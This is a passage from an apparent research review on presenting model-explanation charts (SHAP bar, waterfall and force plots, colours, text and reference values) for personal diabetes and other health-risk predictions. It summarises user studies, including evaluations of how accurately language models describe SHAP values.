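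Wrongly thinking that age had as much effect as BMI does little harm, but a reader who thinks that exercise raised their risk has the explanation backwards and could act on it. The diverging bar chart is therefore the better default when some factors raise a person's risk and others lower it, preferably with the points printed at the end of each bar. Nothing in the third survey suggests that lay readers would object to it.

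A designer could also keep the easy comparisons of a one-sided chart and avoid its weakness by drawing two, one above the other, with the same scale and left edge. For A, the upper chart would show family history, BMI and blood pressure under the heading "raises your risk", and the lower one would show age and exercise under "lowers your risk". If every contribution goes the same way, a single one-sided chart with a clear heading is enough.

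### Radar charts and plain lists

A radar chart has one spoke for each feature, and a line joins the points that mark the values. People can recognise the resulting shape, but its area is misleading because doubling every contribution makes it four times as large. Reordering the spokes also changes the area, and for A's five contributions it can make the shape up to 20% bigger. A spoke also has no obvious place for a negative value. Willson and colleagues tried a radar chart in their second survey but did not report its score, and they left it out of the third.

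Umbrico, Bologna and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight structure-aware explanations for rule-based models*, compared three ways to explain a model that predicts whether a patient will develop arm lymphoedema, a swelling of the arm, after radiotherapy for breast cancer. For each of four realistic patients, participants saw the raw rules the model had applied, a radar chart of the contributing factors, and a list of the factors with a percentage for each. They rated how interpretable and how useful each explanation was, from 1 to 5.

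| Version | Interpretability | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Raw rules | 2.06 | 2.46 |
| Radar chart | 3.45 | 3.33 |
| List with percentages | 3.85 | 3.82 |

The rules did significantly worse than the radar chart and the list, which did not differ significantly from each other. These are again self-ratings. The rules also had a disadvantage unrelated to their visual format, because the radar chart and the list combined the model's 79 inputs into 29 broader factors, while the rules used the original inputs.

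The participants were a convenience sample of 30 people, 29 of whom gave complete answers. Some were AI experts. The others included health professionals, clinical researchers and caregivers. The team deliberately collected no other information about them, so there is no way to know how many were lay readers of the kind a patient app would serve. Experts and non-experts gave similar ratings.

The list did at least as well as the chart, and people can use it without reading a chart, so it is a serious option for a small screen with only a few factors. Umbrico and colleagues based its percentages on how often each factor appeared in the model's rules. That measure has no plus or minus sign, so the list, like the diabetes app's pie chart, doesn't show whether a factor raises or lowers the risk. A list of contributions in points can easily show this, because "Age: −5 points" takes up little more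 room than "Age: 17%".

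## Deciding whether to show how the contributions add up

A diverging bar chart of A's contributions shows five bars but not how they take the risk from the average of 10% to A's 24%. Waterfall and force plots show each step along a scale, which makes them more complicated to read. Designers therefore need to know whether readers gain anything from seeing the steps.

### What the path adds to a bar chart

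A waterfall plot shows the running total up to 24%, but it helps less with other sums. To find the combined contribution of BMI and blood pressure, a reader still has to add 6 and 4, as with a bar chart, because the bar for age lies between them. In a force plot, the two bars are side by side and cover the stretch from 2% to 12%, so the reader can see their sum as a single length of 10 points.

The force plot's drawback is its width. Its segments lie end to end, so the strip is always as long as the total influence, which is 30 points for A. In a plotting area 300 pixels wide, each point of risk gets 10 pixels, compared with about 17 in a waterfall plot and 18 in a diverging bar chart. A's exercise segment is then 30 pixels wide, too narrow for the word "exercise" at a normal text size.

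Each segment's fraction of the strip in a force plot is the feature's percentage share, so the plot presents shares as the diabetes app's pie chart does, but along a line. Unlike the pie, it has a scale and separates features that raise the prediction from those that lower it. By default, SHAP's software labels a segment only if its share is above 5%, so a chart of many features can contain several thin segments with no label.

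Waterfall plots have limits too. SHAP's version shows ten rows by default and, if there are more features than that, merges the smallest contributions into one row. The total is still right, but the reader can't see how much each merged feature contributed. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) adds that waterfall plots suit only models with a single output. A model that sorts people into no diabetes, prediabetes and diabetes gives every feature three contributions, and one set of bars can't show them all.

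### Testing the three plots on house prices

Collaris and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether the path helps. They trained a model to predict Boston-area house prices from 1970s data, using 12 features such as the crime rate, the number of rooms and the tax rate. They analysed answers from 267 participants recruited online, all with at least a bachelor's degree.

Each participant saw explanations for two houses, each drawn as a different type of plot. The three types were a diverging bar chart, a waterfall plot and a force plot. The team varied which plot and which house came first, so that neither order nor house would favour a particular plot.

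Readers answered nine questions about each plot. Two were about importance, such as which feature contributed most to the price, four were about direction, and three were about how the contributions add up. The team expected readers to do better with the waterfall and force plots, because those plots show more information.

To analyse the answers, the team used logistic regression, a statistical method that here estimates the chance of a right answer from the plot, the type of question and the order. Its results are in log-odds, the scale that SHAP often uses for contributions. For importance questions with the bar chart, the figure is 1.94. Two steps turn it into a probability:

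odds = e^1.94 = 6.96

probability = 6.96 / (1 + 6.96) = 87%

Readers of the bar chart gave about seven right answers for every wrong one. The force plot's coefficient of −0.74 lowers the log-odds of a right answer to 1.20, which gives odds of 3.32 and a probability of 3.32 / 4.32, or 77%. Readers of the force plot therefore got 23% of these questions wrong, compared with 13% for readers of the bar chart.

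The other combinations work in the same way, after adding the coefficients for the type of question and for how each plot did on that type:

| Type of question | Bar chart | Waterfall plot | Force plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance (2 questions) | 87% | 88% | 77% |
| Direction (4 questions) | 44% | 47% | 44% |
| Adding (3 questions) | 49% | 56% | 40% |

These are estimates for a typical participant, averaged over both orders. Some people are much better at these questions than others, so the percentages for the whole group would be slightly closer to 50%. For importance questions, they would be roughly 85% with the bar chart and 74% with the force plot.

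The differences between the bar chart and the waterfall plot are not statistically significant. For importance questions, the 95% interval for the waterfall plot is about 83% to 92%, so it is unlikely to be much better or worse than the bar chart. The result for adding is less certain, because the waterfall plot's 7-point lead is in the direction the team expected and a study of this size could miss a small benefit.

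Readers did worse with the force plot than with the bar chart on questions about importance and adding contributions, but not on questions about direction. Across all nine questions, they gave about half a correct answer fewer on average with the force plot. They also rated it as less informative and took longer to answer importance questions with it.

Questions about direction and adding were much harder than questions about importance with every plot, partly because of how the team worded them. Each importance question had one right answer out of four, but several of the others told participants to select everything that applied. One direction question asked what would happen to the price if a feature increased. SHAP values cannot show this, but 91% of participants thought they could tell. One adding question asked for the smallest set of features, out of all 12, that would put the price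 above a certain amount. Many people seem to have overlooked the word "minimal", and 52% would have been right without it. Leaving out these two questions did not change the main findings.

So most people may be able to tell which way a bar points, despite the 44% for direction. But these participants were graduates answering at their own pace, and they still got about half of the harder questions wrong.

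### Practice and redesign

Participants generally did better with the second plot they saw. They did worst with the force plot when they saw it first, but nearly as well with it as with the other plots when they had already used a bar chart or waterfall plot. When the waterfall plot came second, they did slightly better with it than with the bar chart on tasks involving direction and adding.

A patient opening a risk result for the first time is like a study participant looking at the first house. The early difficulty with force plots therefore matters more for a letter or a one-off result than for an app that people open every day.

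Collaris and colleagues suspected that some of SHAP's design choices were to blame, so they redesigned two of the plots and tested them on 279 new participants. Their waterfall plot ran from top to bottom instead of bottom to top, and their force plot showed positive contributions on the right instead of the left. Neither change clearly helped. The redesigned force plot seemed to trail the bar chart by less than the original did, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

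Participants in this follow-up did somewhat worse on importance questions than those in the earlier study, even with the bar chart, which the team had not redesigned. The drop is probably due to a difference between the two groups, so small differences between the studies may not mean much. Participants' skills and experience made little difference to which plot worked best.

The team's advice is to avoid force plots and, more tentatively, to prefer bar charts to waterfall plots because they are simpler.

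### Six displays of a loan decision

*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* is mainly about trust in biased models, but it also tested comprehension. Kaufman and colleagues had 438 people, most with little or no knowledge of machine learning, read explanations of a model that approves or rejects loans. The model used age, education, occupation, working hours and sex.

After a tutorial about a model that predicts whether someone should wear a coat, each person used only one of six displays for seven loan scenarios. The team gave the displays the same contribution values and order of features wherever it could, so that they differed mainly in presentation. The comprehension score is the number of right answers about the loan decision, the most important feature and the direction of each feature's contribution.

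| Display | What the reader sees | Score |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Diverging bars, a probability bar and a table | 41.2 |
| SHAP waterfall plot | Bars end to end, from baseline to prediction | 39.7 |
| SHAP force plot | One strip, with the two directions meeting at the prediction | 38.7 |
| ELI5 | A coloured table of contributions | 36.3 |
| Ceteris-Paribus | A graph for each feature, showing how the prediction changes with it | 23.9 |
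| Anchors | A rule that is enough to produce the prediction | 23.0 |

LIME's display has a small bar chart of each outcome's probability, a diverging bar chart of the contributions in order of size, and a table of the applicant's details in coloured rows. This display received the highest score, but it has no baseline or running total to show how the contributions add up.

LIME's probability bar and table, which participants specifically praised, may explain its lead better than its diverging bars do. The lead over the waterfall plot is also small, at 1.5 points, and Kaufman and colleagues do not report whether it is statistically significant.

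People did well with this version of LIME even though its positive bars extended to the left rather than the usual right. Collaris and colleagues likewise found no significant gain from moving a force plot's positive side. Keeping risk-raising and risk-lowering features apart seems to matter more than which side each group is on.

The loan study included no questions about adding contributions, so it cannot show whether a waterfall plot helps people combine them. It shows only that the path did not stop people from reading size and direction. When asked which parts of the displays were most and least helpful for understanding the model, 16 people named the baseline as most helpful and 52 as least helpful, while 109 named the bars as most helpful and 32 as least helpful.

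### Why stating size and direction helps

The four highest-scoring displays state the size and direction of each contribution outright. They averaged 39.0 points, compared with 23.5 for the other two.

With a Ceteris-Paribus plot, a reader has to compare how far the lines rise and fall across five graphs and work out whether each of the applicant's values raises or lowers the prediction. An Anchors rule lists the features that determine the decision but doesn't show how much each one contributes.

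The questions favoured displays that answer them directly. A Ceteris-Paribus plot is designed to show what would happen if a feature changed, and Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that other questions might have suited it better. But they also ran an experiment that makes the effect of stating the values clearer, in which they added a pop-up to these plots that gave the model's output and the size and direction of each feature's effect.

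Comprehension rose by 0.68 standard deviations, so a typical reader with the pop-up did better than about 75% of readers without it. The comparison group came from the earlier survey, so the team did not recruit the two groups at the same time, but the difference is large enough to take seriously.

There is a case for printing the points beside each bar. This is easy with a diverging bar chart or a waterfall plot but harder with a force plot, whose narrow segments leave little room for text.

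### Two different results for the force plot

The force plot was clearly the worst of the three plots for house prices, but only a point behind the waterfall plot for loans. Much of this difference may come from the types of question asked. Among the loan displays, only LIME has a published breakdown, and 27.8 of its 41.2 points come from questions about direction. Collaris and colleagues found force plots and bar charts equally good for such questions. Their force plot did worse on questions about importance and adding, which count for little or nothing in the loan scores.

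The number of features probably matters as well. A strip has room for most of its labels with five segments but is crowded with 12. The loan participants also had a tutorial and seven scenarios to get used to one display, while the house-price participants used each plot for only one house. Collaris and colleagues caution that people may find a horizontal strip harder to read than rows of bars, so the idea of opposing forces may not be the problem.

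Readers can therefore use a force plot with a few features after some practice, but neither study gives designers a reason to choose it over bars.

### A warning about confidence

Cunha's *Producing and Evaluating Visual Representations Toward Effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a much smaller study on a topic closer to health risk. She used real diabetes records but told participants that the data came from extraterrestrials with an unknown disease, so that they could not rely on prior knowledge of diabetes. The 11 participants, all with some background in mathematics or statistics, saw one type of SHAP chart and then classified new cases.

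People shown a bar chart got 13 of 32 answers right (41%), and people shown a waterfall plot got 8 of 32 right (25%). But the waterfall group reported low confidence in only 17% of their answers, compared with 36% for the bar chart group.

Four people per chart is too few to show which chart is better. Both groups also did worse than chance, partly because Cunha deliberately included cases the model had got wrong. The result is still a reason to test whether waterfall plots make readers overconfident.

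### From houses and loans to health

The ranking of the plots will probably carry over to health risk better than the percentages will, because crowded labels and narrow segments cause the same trouble whatever the model predicts. Collaris and colleagues expect their results to hold in other fields because they asked about general properties of contributions, but they recommend repeating the study in healthcare.

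It is much harder to predict how many patients would answer correctly. Nobody in either study was reading about their own house, loan or health. The house-price participants were all graduates, and people who take paid online surveys are used to following instructions on a screen. A worried patient without a degree might well do worse.

The units differ too. House prices are in dollars, which people add up every day, and an average price is easy to understand as a starting point. Loan predictions are closer to health predictions because the model also produces a probability, but the participants only had to say whether it would approve the loan, and a diabetes risk of 24% doesn't come with a yes-or-no decision.

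Patients may be unable to interpret even the numbers on the axis. A lung cancer force plot in *Enhanced and Interpretable Prediction of Multiple Cancer Types* starts from a baseline of −3.324 and ends at a prediction of −5.99. These numbers are negative, so they can't be probabilities. If they are log-odds, they correspond to a baseline risk of about 3.5% and a predicted risk of about 0.25%, which a patient couldn't work out from the plot.

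SHAP's force plot has a setting that relabels the axis with probabilities, but the segments keep their log-odds lengths, so two segments of equal length can still represent different changes in risk. Even among the cardiovascular healthcare staff in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, who liked SHAP's bars and colours, several found the axis labels and units unclear until someone explained them.

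A path from baseline to prediction makes sense to lay readers only if both ends are risks they recognise. Designers who have only log-odds contributions should not draw such a path.

### Where this leaves pie charts

Neither study included a pie chart. Collaris and colleagues used only the most common plots for explaining a single prediction, because each extra plot would have required about 100 more participants. Kaufman and colleagues chose six displays from popular explanation software.

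The two studies therefore can't show how a pie would compare with a diverging bar chart. The loan study gives an indirect reason to doubt that a pie would do as well, since displays that stated both size and direction did best, and the diabetes app's pie shows only shares and colours.

### Choosing a display for A

For a first-time reader, the diverging bar chart is still the better starting point, since the waterfall plot is more complicated and brought no measurable gain. A line of text under the bar chart can show how the contributions add up: "Average risk 10% + 22 points − 8 points = your risk, 24%." Neither study tested such a line.

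Some readers may want more detail than a simple chart gives. An eye-tracking experiment summarised on the University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Explainability* page found that people do not necessarily prefer simple explanations and find some explanations useful only in certain situations. Collaris and colleagues suggest a bar chart that shows, on request, how the contributions add up. A waterfall plot in points of risk would suit the view shown on request, because readers did about as well with it as with bars and would already have seen the simpler chart.

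## Adding text, colour and reference values

A first-time reader of a diverging bar chart of A's contributions may not know what BMI is, what a red bar means, or whether A's BMI of, say, 31 is high. Designers can answer these questions by adding a few sentences, a colour scheme and a comparison value. Researchers have studied text far more than the other two, though mostly by asking people how well they think they understand the chart.

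### Sentences instead of charts

In the cancer-risk experiment, Rago and colleagues compared text with charts. They showed fictitious patients to 94 members of the public, recruited online, and 69 medical students. Each person saw four patients, two with a SHAP chart and two with an explanation from Occlusion-1, the method that resets one feature at a time. Half the people saw the Occlusion-1 explanations as charts and half as text.

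The text listed the six largest effects, one per line. For Joyce, the first line stated that difficulty swallowing "increased this risk by 30.793% (relative to no difficulty swallowing)". Every chart also came with a short note on how to read the colours and percentages.

After each patient, people rated from 0 to 10 how well they understood the explanation. The public gave the Occlusion-1 text an average of 6.55, the SHAP charts 5.62 and the Occlusion-1 charts 5.49. The students gave 6.73, 6.18 and 6.81, in the same order. People also rated how much they trusted each explanation. The table shows how much higher the Occlusion-1 versions scored than the SHAP chart on both scales, after allowing for differences between people and between patients. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

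| Version | Understanding, public | Understanding, students | Trust, public | Trust, students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion-1 chart | +0.04 | +0.51 | +0.39 | +0.57* |
| Occlusion-1 text | +0.80* | +0.67* | +0.46* | +0.23 |

Changing the method behind the chart made no difference to how well the public felt they understood it, but changing to text made a difference of roughly 0.4 to 1.2 points. The public also rated the Occlusion-1 text about one point above the Occlusion-1 chart, although this gap is less certain because different people rated each one. The students rated the text and the chart about equally.

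The trust results are less consistent. The public significantly favoured the text over the SHAP chart, while the students significantly favoured the Occlusion-1 chart. The paper also misprints the students' average trust in SHAP charts as 6.73, which would be the highest of the three, although the sentence describes SHAP charts as the least trusted. The same average and standard deviation appear earlier as the students' rating of how well they understood the Occlusion-1 text, so someone probably copied them by mistake. The regression estimates suggest a true figure of about 5.5.

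Rago and colleagues tested only three of the four combinations of method and format, which limits what designers can conclude from the experiment. They left out SHAP as text because they could not find wording that was both faithful to SHAP's averaging and easy to follow, and they thought a simplified version would make the test unfair.

Text beat the SHAP chart in both groups, but the two differed in method as well as format. Among the public, the Occlusion-1 chart did no better than the SHAP chart, which suggests that format mattered more. These results show only that text helped with Occlusion-1 figures, which are easy to put into a sentence. A's contributions are SHAP values, and nobody in this experiment read SHAP values as text.

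People were no better at picking the correct definition of an Occlusion-1 percentage than of a SHAP one, so the ratings are also not evidence of better understanding. Rago and colleagues cite a similar mismatch in a study by Szymanski and colleagues, where lay users preferred visual explanations but misread them more often than text.

### Text beside a chart

Most apps can include both text and a chart. Willson and colleagues surveyed 183 people for the diabetes app, and 85.2% considered explanatory text essential. With that many people, the true figure is probably between 80% and 90%, so this is one of the firmest findings about what the public wants from these displays.

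Evidence that the text worked is weaker. The 12 people who tried the app rated the graph and text together 4.67 out of 5 for helpfulness and the text 4.50 for clarity, well above the 3.75 they gave each chart. Nobody used a version without text, so the 4.67 reflects how helpful people thought the combination was, and it may be mostly due to the text.

Dwiyanti and colleagues asked five laypeople and two doctors to rate how understandable they found three versions of an explanation: a SHAP chart alone, the chart with text that ChatGPT wrote from a bare request, and the chart with text that ChatGPT wrote after receiving readable feature names, definitions and the model's purpose. The laypeople's average ratings rose from 1.55 to 2.64 to 3.28 out of 5. The doctors' average ratings rose from 3.25 to 3.9 to 4.2, and the doctors preferred short text to long.

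Five people are too few to measure the gain, but the order makes sense, because a sentence about "GGT" helps little if the reader doesn't know GGT is a liver enzyme. Some participants also valued having the explanation in their own language. Even the best version scored only slightly above the middle of the scale.

A much larger study, *Data storytelling meets interpretable machine learning* (Chao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), found a smaller benefit. It collected 379 valid questionnaires from non-experts about predicted house prices. People rated SHAP plots alone and the same kind of plots inside a short "data story", which gave the prediction, the features behind it and then a conclusion. On a five-point scale for ease of understanding, the story scored 3.86 and the plots alone 3.71 for explaining why the model had not predicted a different price. For explaining what would happen if some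 features changed, the scores were 3.87 and 3.71.

These gaps are statistically significant but only about a sixth of a standard deviation. 76% of people agreed that the story was easy to understand in the first case, compared with 66% for the plots alone. The plots were waterfall and force plots, so text might add even less to a simple bar chart. The questionnaire had no questions with right answers.

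Patients may want less text than these surveys suggest. Allaart, van Houwelingen and colleagues (2025), in *The Significance of a Cerebrovascular Accident Outcome Prediction Model*, held focus groups in the Netherlands with nine stroke patients and four carers. They compared an explanation that used red and green bars with a short text that named the most important features but not how much each contributed. Most participants preferred the version with more graphics, partly because a stroke can make reading and concentrating difficult. Several still found the graphics hard to understand and wanted a clinician to go through them or a simple written explanation beside them.

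*The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of explanations under EU data protection law, reports that experts found a SHAP plot confusing. One expert recommended more detail or examples because they usually understood written text better than plots. Offering both formats is a reasonable way to serve readers who prefer text and those who prefer plots, provided that the text is short enough to skip.

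### Stories or plain statements

Text can state the facts directly or present them as a story. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) compared the two with 240 people and scored their answers, which makes this the strongest test of wording here. However, the participants studied causal graphs rather than charts of risk predictions. The arrows in these graphs show what affects what, such as how private tutoring affects sleep, anxiety and exam results. Participants also had to know roughly what "controlling for a variable" means, so they were not typical lay readers.

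Everyone saw the same graphs. Half read a direct explanation, and half read a story with fictional characters that gave the same facts at almost the same length. The story group answered 91.5% of the six questions correctly and the direct group 87.9%. In the main analysis, the odds of a right answer were 1.55 times as high with the story, but the 95% interval ran from 0.34 to 7.10, so the story could have either helped or hurt a lot. In a second analysis, which averaged over the whole group, the story's benefit was barely significant.

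Most people (77%) got all six questions right, so there was little room for either text to improve scores. The story's clearest effect was to make readers feel more present in the situation. They did not trust the model more or find the task easier.

In a follow-up, 24 other people could switch freely between the graph, the direct text and the story. Twenty of them used the direct text to check details such as whether an effect was positive or negative. Nearly all used the story to make sense of unfamiliar topics, or thought it useful for that, but seven found its characters and plot distracting. Twenty-two complained about length, repetition or jargon, and 21 said they wanted a short explanation first, with more detail on request.

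A's chart needs a plain statement, the kind of text people used for checking, because one word can show whether a factor raises or lowers the risk. A story about someone like A would take longer to read, and readers could easily mistake the character's circumstances for their own.

### A sentence for A's BMI

The diabetes app explains each factor in three parts: whether it raises or lowers the risk, by how much, and what the factor is. For A's BMI, a good sentence would be:

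"Your BMI of 31 raised your estimated risk of diabetes by about 6 percentage points; BMI compares your weight with your height."

"Raised" gives the direction without relying on colour or position. "About 6 percentage points" gives the size in the same unit as the 24%, which avoids the confusion that a share such as "20% of total influence" causes. "Estimated" shows that the 6 points come from the model's calculation, not a doctor's measurement. The last part defines BMI in everyday words.

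The sentence for age would differ only in direction: "Your age lowered your estimated risk by about 5 percentage points." Family history, unlike age, needs a definition because readers may not know whether a grandparent or cousin counts. One note below the chart can explain that "raised" and "lowered" are relative to the average risk of 10%.

"Raised by 6 points" is slightly loose wording for a SHAP contribution, because it could suggest that A's risk would be 6 points lower with an average BMI, which the contribution does not show. "Accounts for about 6 points of the difference from the average" is more exact but longer and harder to read. The short version is a fair compromise if the display includes an explanation elsewhere that the points don't predict what would happen if a value changed.

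Five such sentences take up much of a phone screen. Long text put off most people in the follow-up by Deng and colleagues, so a designer could keep the direction and size beside each bar and show the definition only when the reader taps the feature's name. A printed letter could list the definitions at the end.

### When a language model writes the text

The diabetes app uses OpenAI's large language model GPT-4o to write its sentences. Willson and colleagues gave the model definitions of the features, example answers and a fixed output format to keep the sentences factual. They did not report how often the sentences matched the SHAP values, and other researchers have found that mismatches are common.

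Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, had five language models explain unfavourable decisions about loans, jobs and education using the three largest SHAP values. The models stated the features' values correctly 93% to nearly 100% of the time, but were much less reliable on direction, meaning whether each feature raised or lowered the prediction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 98.6% of directions right and GPT-4.1 got 94.4%, but GPT-4o mini, a smaller model from the same family as the app's, got only 71.2%. If the errors were spread evenly, even a model with 98.6% accuracy would give a wrong direction in about 4 of every 100 three-feature explanations. Newer models may well do better, but an app's explanations won't improve until its developer changes the model.

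Most of the errors about the direction of a feature's effect were what the researchers call plausible falsehoods, which sound reasonable but contradict the SHAP values. In 86% of cases, the text gave a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the decision against them. For example, the loan model counted a "critical" credit history in the applicant's favour, and GPT-4o mini never described this correctly.

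Similar errors can occur in text about health risk. QCancer lowers Joyce's predicted risk because of her BMI of 30.6, but a language model could easily write that her high BMI raised it, because that is what people expect. Readers are unlikely to notice this error, since it agrees with what they already believe. If the chart beside the text is correct, the two will contradict each other, and readers will have no way to tell which is right.

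Errors can also affect some groups more than others. In the job data, having one to five years of experience counted in an employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases. More women than men had experience in this range, so the model gave the right direction for the most important feature for 37% of women and 70% of men.

The other common mistakes involve facts that come from somewhere else:

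- **The wrong person's value.** GPT-4o mini sometimes replaced an employee's details with the most common value among successful employees, which the researchers had supplied for comparison. Some people with outside job offers read that they had few.
- **The wrong prediction.** Dwiyanti and colleagues found that ChatGPT sometimes confused the average prediction with the person's own. For A, this would mean reporting a risk of 10% instead of 24%. They now include definitions of both in the instructions.
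- **A feature the model did not use.** Some students read that their poor health affected the prediction of whether they would fail, although the instructions stated that the model had ignored health.
- **An invented cause.** In the liver example from Dwiyanti and colleagues, the text adds that a high enzyme level is "possibly due to alcohol use". Nothing in the SHAP values shows this, and a patient who doesn't drink could find it upsetting.

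A program can catch some errors in generated explanations. He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, started with 100 explanations, 40 of them about diabetes or stroke, and found that 31 gave the wrong order, direction or value for at least one feature. They deliberately chose the worst of four batches. A language model listed the order, direction and value that each explanation gave for every feature, and ordinary code compared the list with the SHAP values. A language model then rewrote any explanation that did not match. In the best version of this system, 3 explanations still had errors after the rewriting.

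Making the text read more smoothly undid most of the gain. When He and Martens added a step that suggested improvements to the flow, 28 explanations in one version and 25 in another ended up with errors, mostly because the features were no longer in order of importance. The check also detects only the errors it was designed to find, so it would miss the remark about alcohol.

For a display like A's, a fixed template is safer. The program fills in the feature's name, value, direction and points, and adds a one-sentence definition that a clinician has approved in advance. Templates sound repetitive, but that hardly matters with five features. A language model can still draft or translate the definitions beforehand for someone to check.

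### Red, green and blue

SHAP's software draws increases in red and decreases in blue by default. The diabetes app uses red and green instead. In the cancer study, Rago and colleagues compared red and blue SHAP charts with red and green Occlusion-1 charts, so colour was another small difference between the two.

Red and green have an advantage in charts of health risk because many readers take them to mean danger and safety before they find the legend. Blue has no such meaning, so readers have to learn that it stands for lower risk.

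One disadvantage of colour is that about one man in 12 and one woman in 200 are colour blind, and most of them have trouble telling some reds and greens apart. This matters most in a pie chart or a one-sided bar chart, where only colour shows direction. Red and blue are easier for most of these readers to distinguish.

Changing the colours is unlikely to solve every problem. In *See What I Mean?* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2025), 455 people judged whether a model had classified an image correctly, using a heat map that coloured the parts of the image that mattered most. The 78 people who reported a visual impairment, 55 of whom were colour-blind, were less confident than the others and found the task harder. A palette designed for colour-blind readers did not close this gap, and if anything the gap was wider with it than with a plain blue, white and red palette.

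Accuracy was the same with every palette, but it was only about 51% on a yes-or-no question, hardly better than guessing, so the task was too hard to show whether colour affects understanding. Heat maps also use continuous shades, whereas a risk chart needs only two colours. The study is mainly a reason to test an accessible palette with colour-blind readers before relying on it.

Readers may also see green and look no further, although it means only that a feature makes the risk lower than it would otherwise be. Person A has two green bars and a risk of 24%. Person C would see green bars for family history, BMI and blood pressure, but about one in 14 people with C's risk of 7.2% would still develop diabetes.

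Colours can also mislead when the predicted event is a good one. If a stroke model predicts the chance of walking independently again, SHAP's default colours would show a feature that raises that chance in red, even though it is good news. Designers should choose colours by what the change means to the reader rather than by its mathematical sign.

The safest colours for A's diverging bar chart are a red and a blue that differ in brightness, so that they remain distinct on a black-and-white printout. If the app uses traffic-light colours for the overall risk level, using blue instead of green also prevents readers from taking a bar's colour to mean that the overall risk is low.

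### The reader's value beside a reference value

"BMI 31" means little to someone who doesn't know what a usual BMI is. A chart can include three kinds of comparison value, each giving the reader different information.

One kind of reference value is the baseline that the explanation starts from. Rago and colleagues printed each patient's own value in bold and the baseline patient's in grey, so the age of a patient named Joyce appeared as 65 beside 40. Their text also gave the baseline, in phrases such as "relative to age of 40". This matches the calculation exactly, because the method replaced 65 with 40.

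An average can also serve as a reference value. Van den Bulck and colleagues gave their language models the average for people who had received the favourable decision, which they considered more relevant than the average for everyone. One loan applicant read that the 48-month loan they had asked for was far longer than the average of about 18 months among approved applicants.

The diabetes app uses an ideal range instead. Its BMI card ends with the user's value under "Nilai Anda" ("your value") and the standard range under "Nilai Ideal" ("ideal value"). Patients probably find this comparison the most useful, but it can conflict with the chart. On such a card, Joyce's BMI of 30.6 would be above the ideal range but have a green bar, because it lowers her predicted cancer risk. Both are correct, but a reader would struggle to reconcile them.

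Ideal values also depend on which guideline the designer follows. The app describes a user with a BMI of 24.7 as overweight, although the usual international threshold is 25. Some guidelines use 23 for Asian populations. The card should name the standard, particularly if users may have heard a different one from their doctor. Some features, such as age, have no ideal value, and people cannot change others, such as family history.

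Placing an ideal value next to a contribution can also mislead readers. A reader who sees "BMI 31, ideal 18.5 to 23, +6 points" may conclude that reaching the ideal range would lower the risk by 6 points. But the 6 points are relative to the average prediction, not the ideal range, so reaching that range could change the prediction by more or less than 6 points.

An average can mislead more subtly, because SHAP's usual baseline is the average prediction, which differs from the prediction for a person with average values. BMI can therefore make a small contribution even for someone whose BMI is exactly average. A designer who wants every comparison to match the calculation can use a reference person as the baseline, as Rago and colleagues did, and print that person's values.

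How much any of these values helps readers is unknown. Rago and colleagues included baseline values in all three versions of their explanations, and Willson and colleagues did not test their cards without the ideal values. For A, the simplest choice is a row such as "BMI 31 (average 26): +6 points", with any advice about a healthy weight elsewhere on the screen.

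## Allowing for differences in education and data literacy

A lay reader may be an accountant with two degrees or someone who left school at 12. Both could receive A's chart, but a row such as "BMI 31 (average 26): +6 points" is harder for one to understand than for the other. A designer can give everyone the same chart, let readers choose a chart, or teach them to read it. The best approach depends on which differences between readers affect understanding.

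### Four things that researchers measure

Schooling, numeracy, graph literacy and knowledge of AI often go together, but a person can be strong in one and weak in another. Schooling is the easiest to measure, because researchers can ask people for their highest qualification.

Numeracy is the ability to understand and use numbers, especially probabilities. One test question is how many people out of 1,000 would get a disease if the chance of getting it is 10%. The answer is 100. Gaissmaier, Tiede and Garcia-Retamero (2023) used this question in *The Lure of Beauty*, a study of how people choose between charts and numbers. Other researchers ask people how good they are with numbers instead of testing them.

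Mirta Galesic and Rocio Garcia-Retamero developed the standard test of graph literacy, which has 13 questions about health charts and takes about ten minutes. Okan, Janssen and colleagues (2019), in *Using the Short Graph Literacy Scale to Predict Precursors of Health Behavior*, cut it to four questions that take three minutes. The four cover a bar chart, a line chart, a pie chart and an icon array (pictograph). Scores on the two versions are closely correlated (0.90).

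*Assessment of graph literacy among German medical students* describes two questions from the long version of the graph literacy test, both about the same pie chart of cancer deaths. One asks roughly what percentage of the deaths are from lung cancer, whose slice is a quarter of the circle. The other asks about three diseases together, so the reader has to add up slices. The hardest questions ask readers to go beyond the data, for example by continuing a trend.

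On A's bar chart, the easiest kind of question would be how much BMI added, and a harder one would be how much BMI and blood pressure added together. Going beyond the data would mean working out A's risk after losing weight, which the chart cannot show. A high score therefore shows that someone reads ordinary charts well, but not that they know the limits of a contribution chart.

The short test is better for comparing groups than for judging one person. Okan and colleagues report an internal consistency, a measure of how closely answers to the different questions agree, of 0.53 out of 1, while *How Do People Process Different Representations of Statistical Information* reports only 0.33. Low figures are normal for four questions about four different charts. But if the higher figure is right, a person's score is typically off by about 0.8 points out of 4, so someone who scores 2 could easily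 have a true score of 1 or 3. An app should not use such a score to decide which chart a user sees.

Studies usually measure knowledge of AI by asking people to rate their own. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, asked 200 people in the UK to rate their knowledge of machine learning on a five-point scale, and 79% chose "no knowledge" or "negligible knowledge". They asked separately whether people had studied or worked in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM). Okan and colleagues warn that self-ratings of a skill partly reflect motivation and feelings, so they can differ from test results.

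### Which of these predicts understanding

Xuan and colleagues had each person judge eight statements about explanations of disease predictions. The overall score rose by 0.33 points for each step up in education, or about one more right answer over the three steps from a high school diploma to a postgraduate degree. Only four of the 200 people had not finished high school, so the study provides little evidence about readers with very little schooling.

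People with a STEM background did slightly better on the four statements about what an explanation did show, averaging 2.74 compared with 2.46 for those without one. The advantage shrank as education rose, so technical training may matter most for people with less education. Xuan and colleagues also report that people who had taken part in similar studies did better, but the averages they give are 2.50 for these people and 2.51 for the rest.

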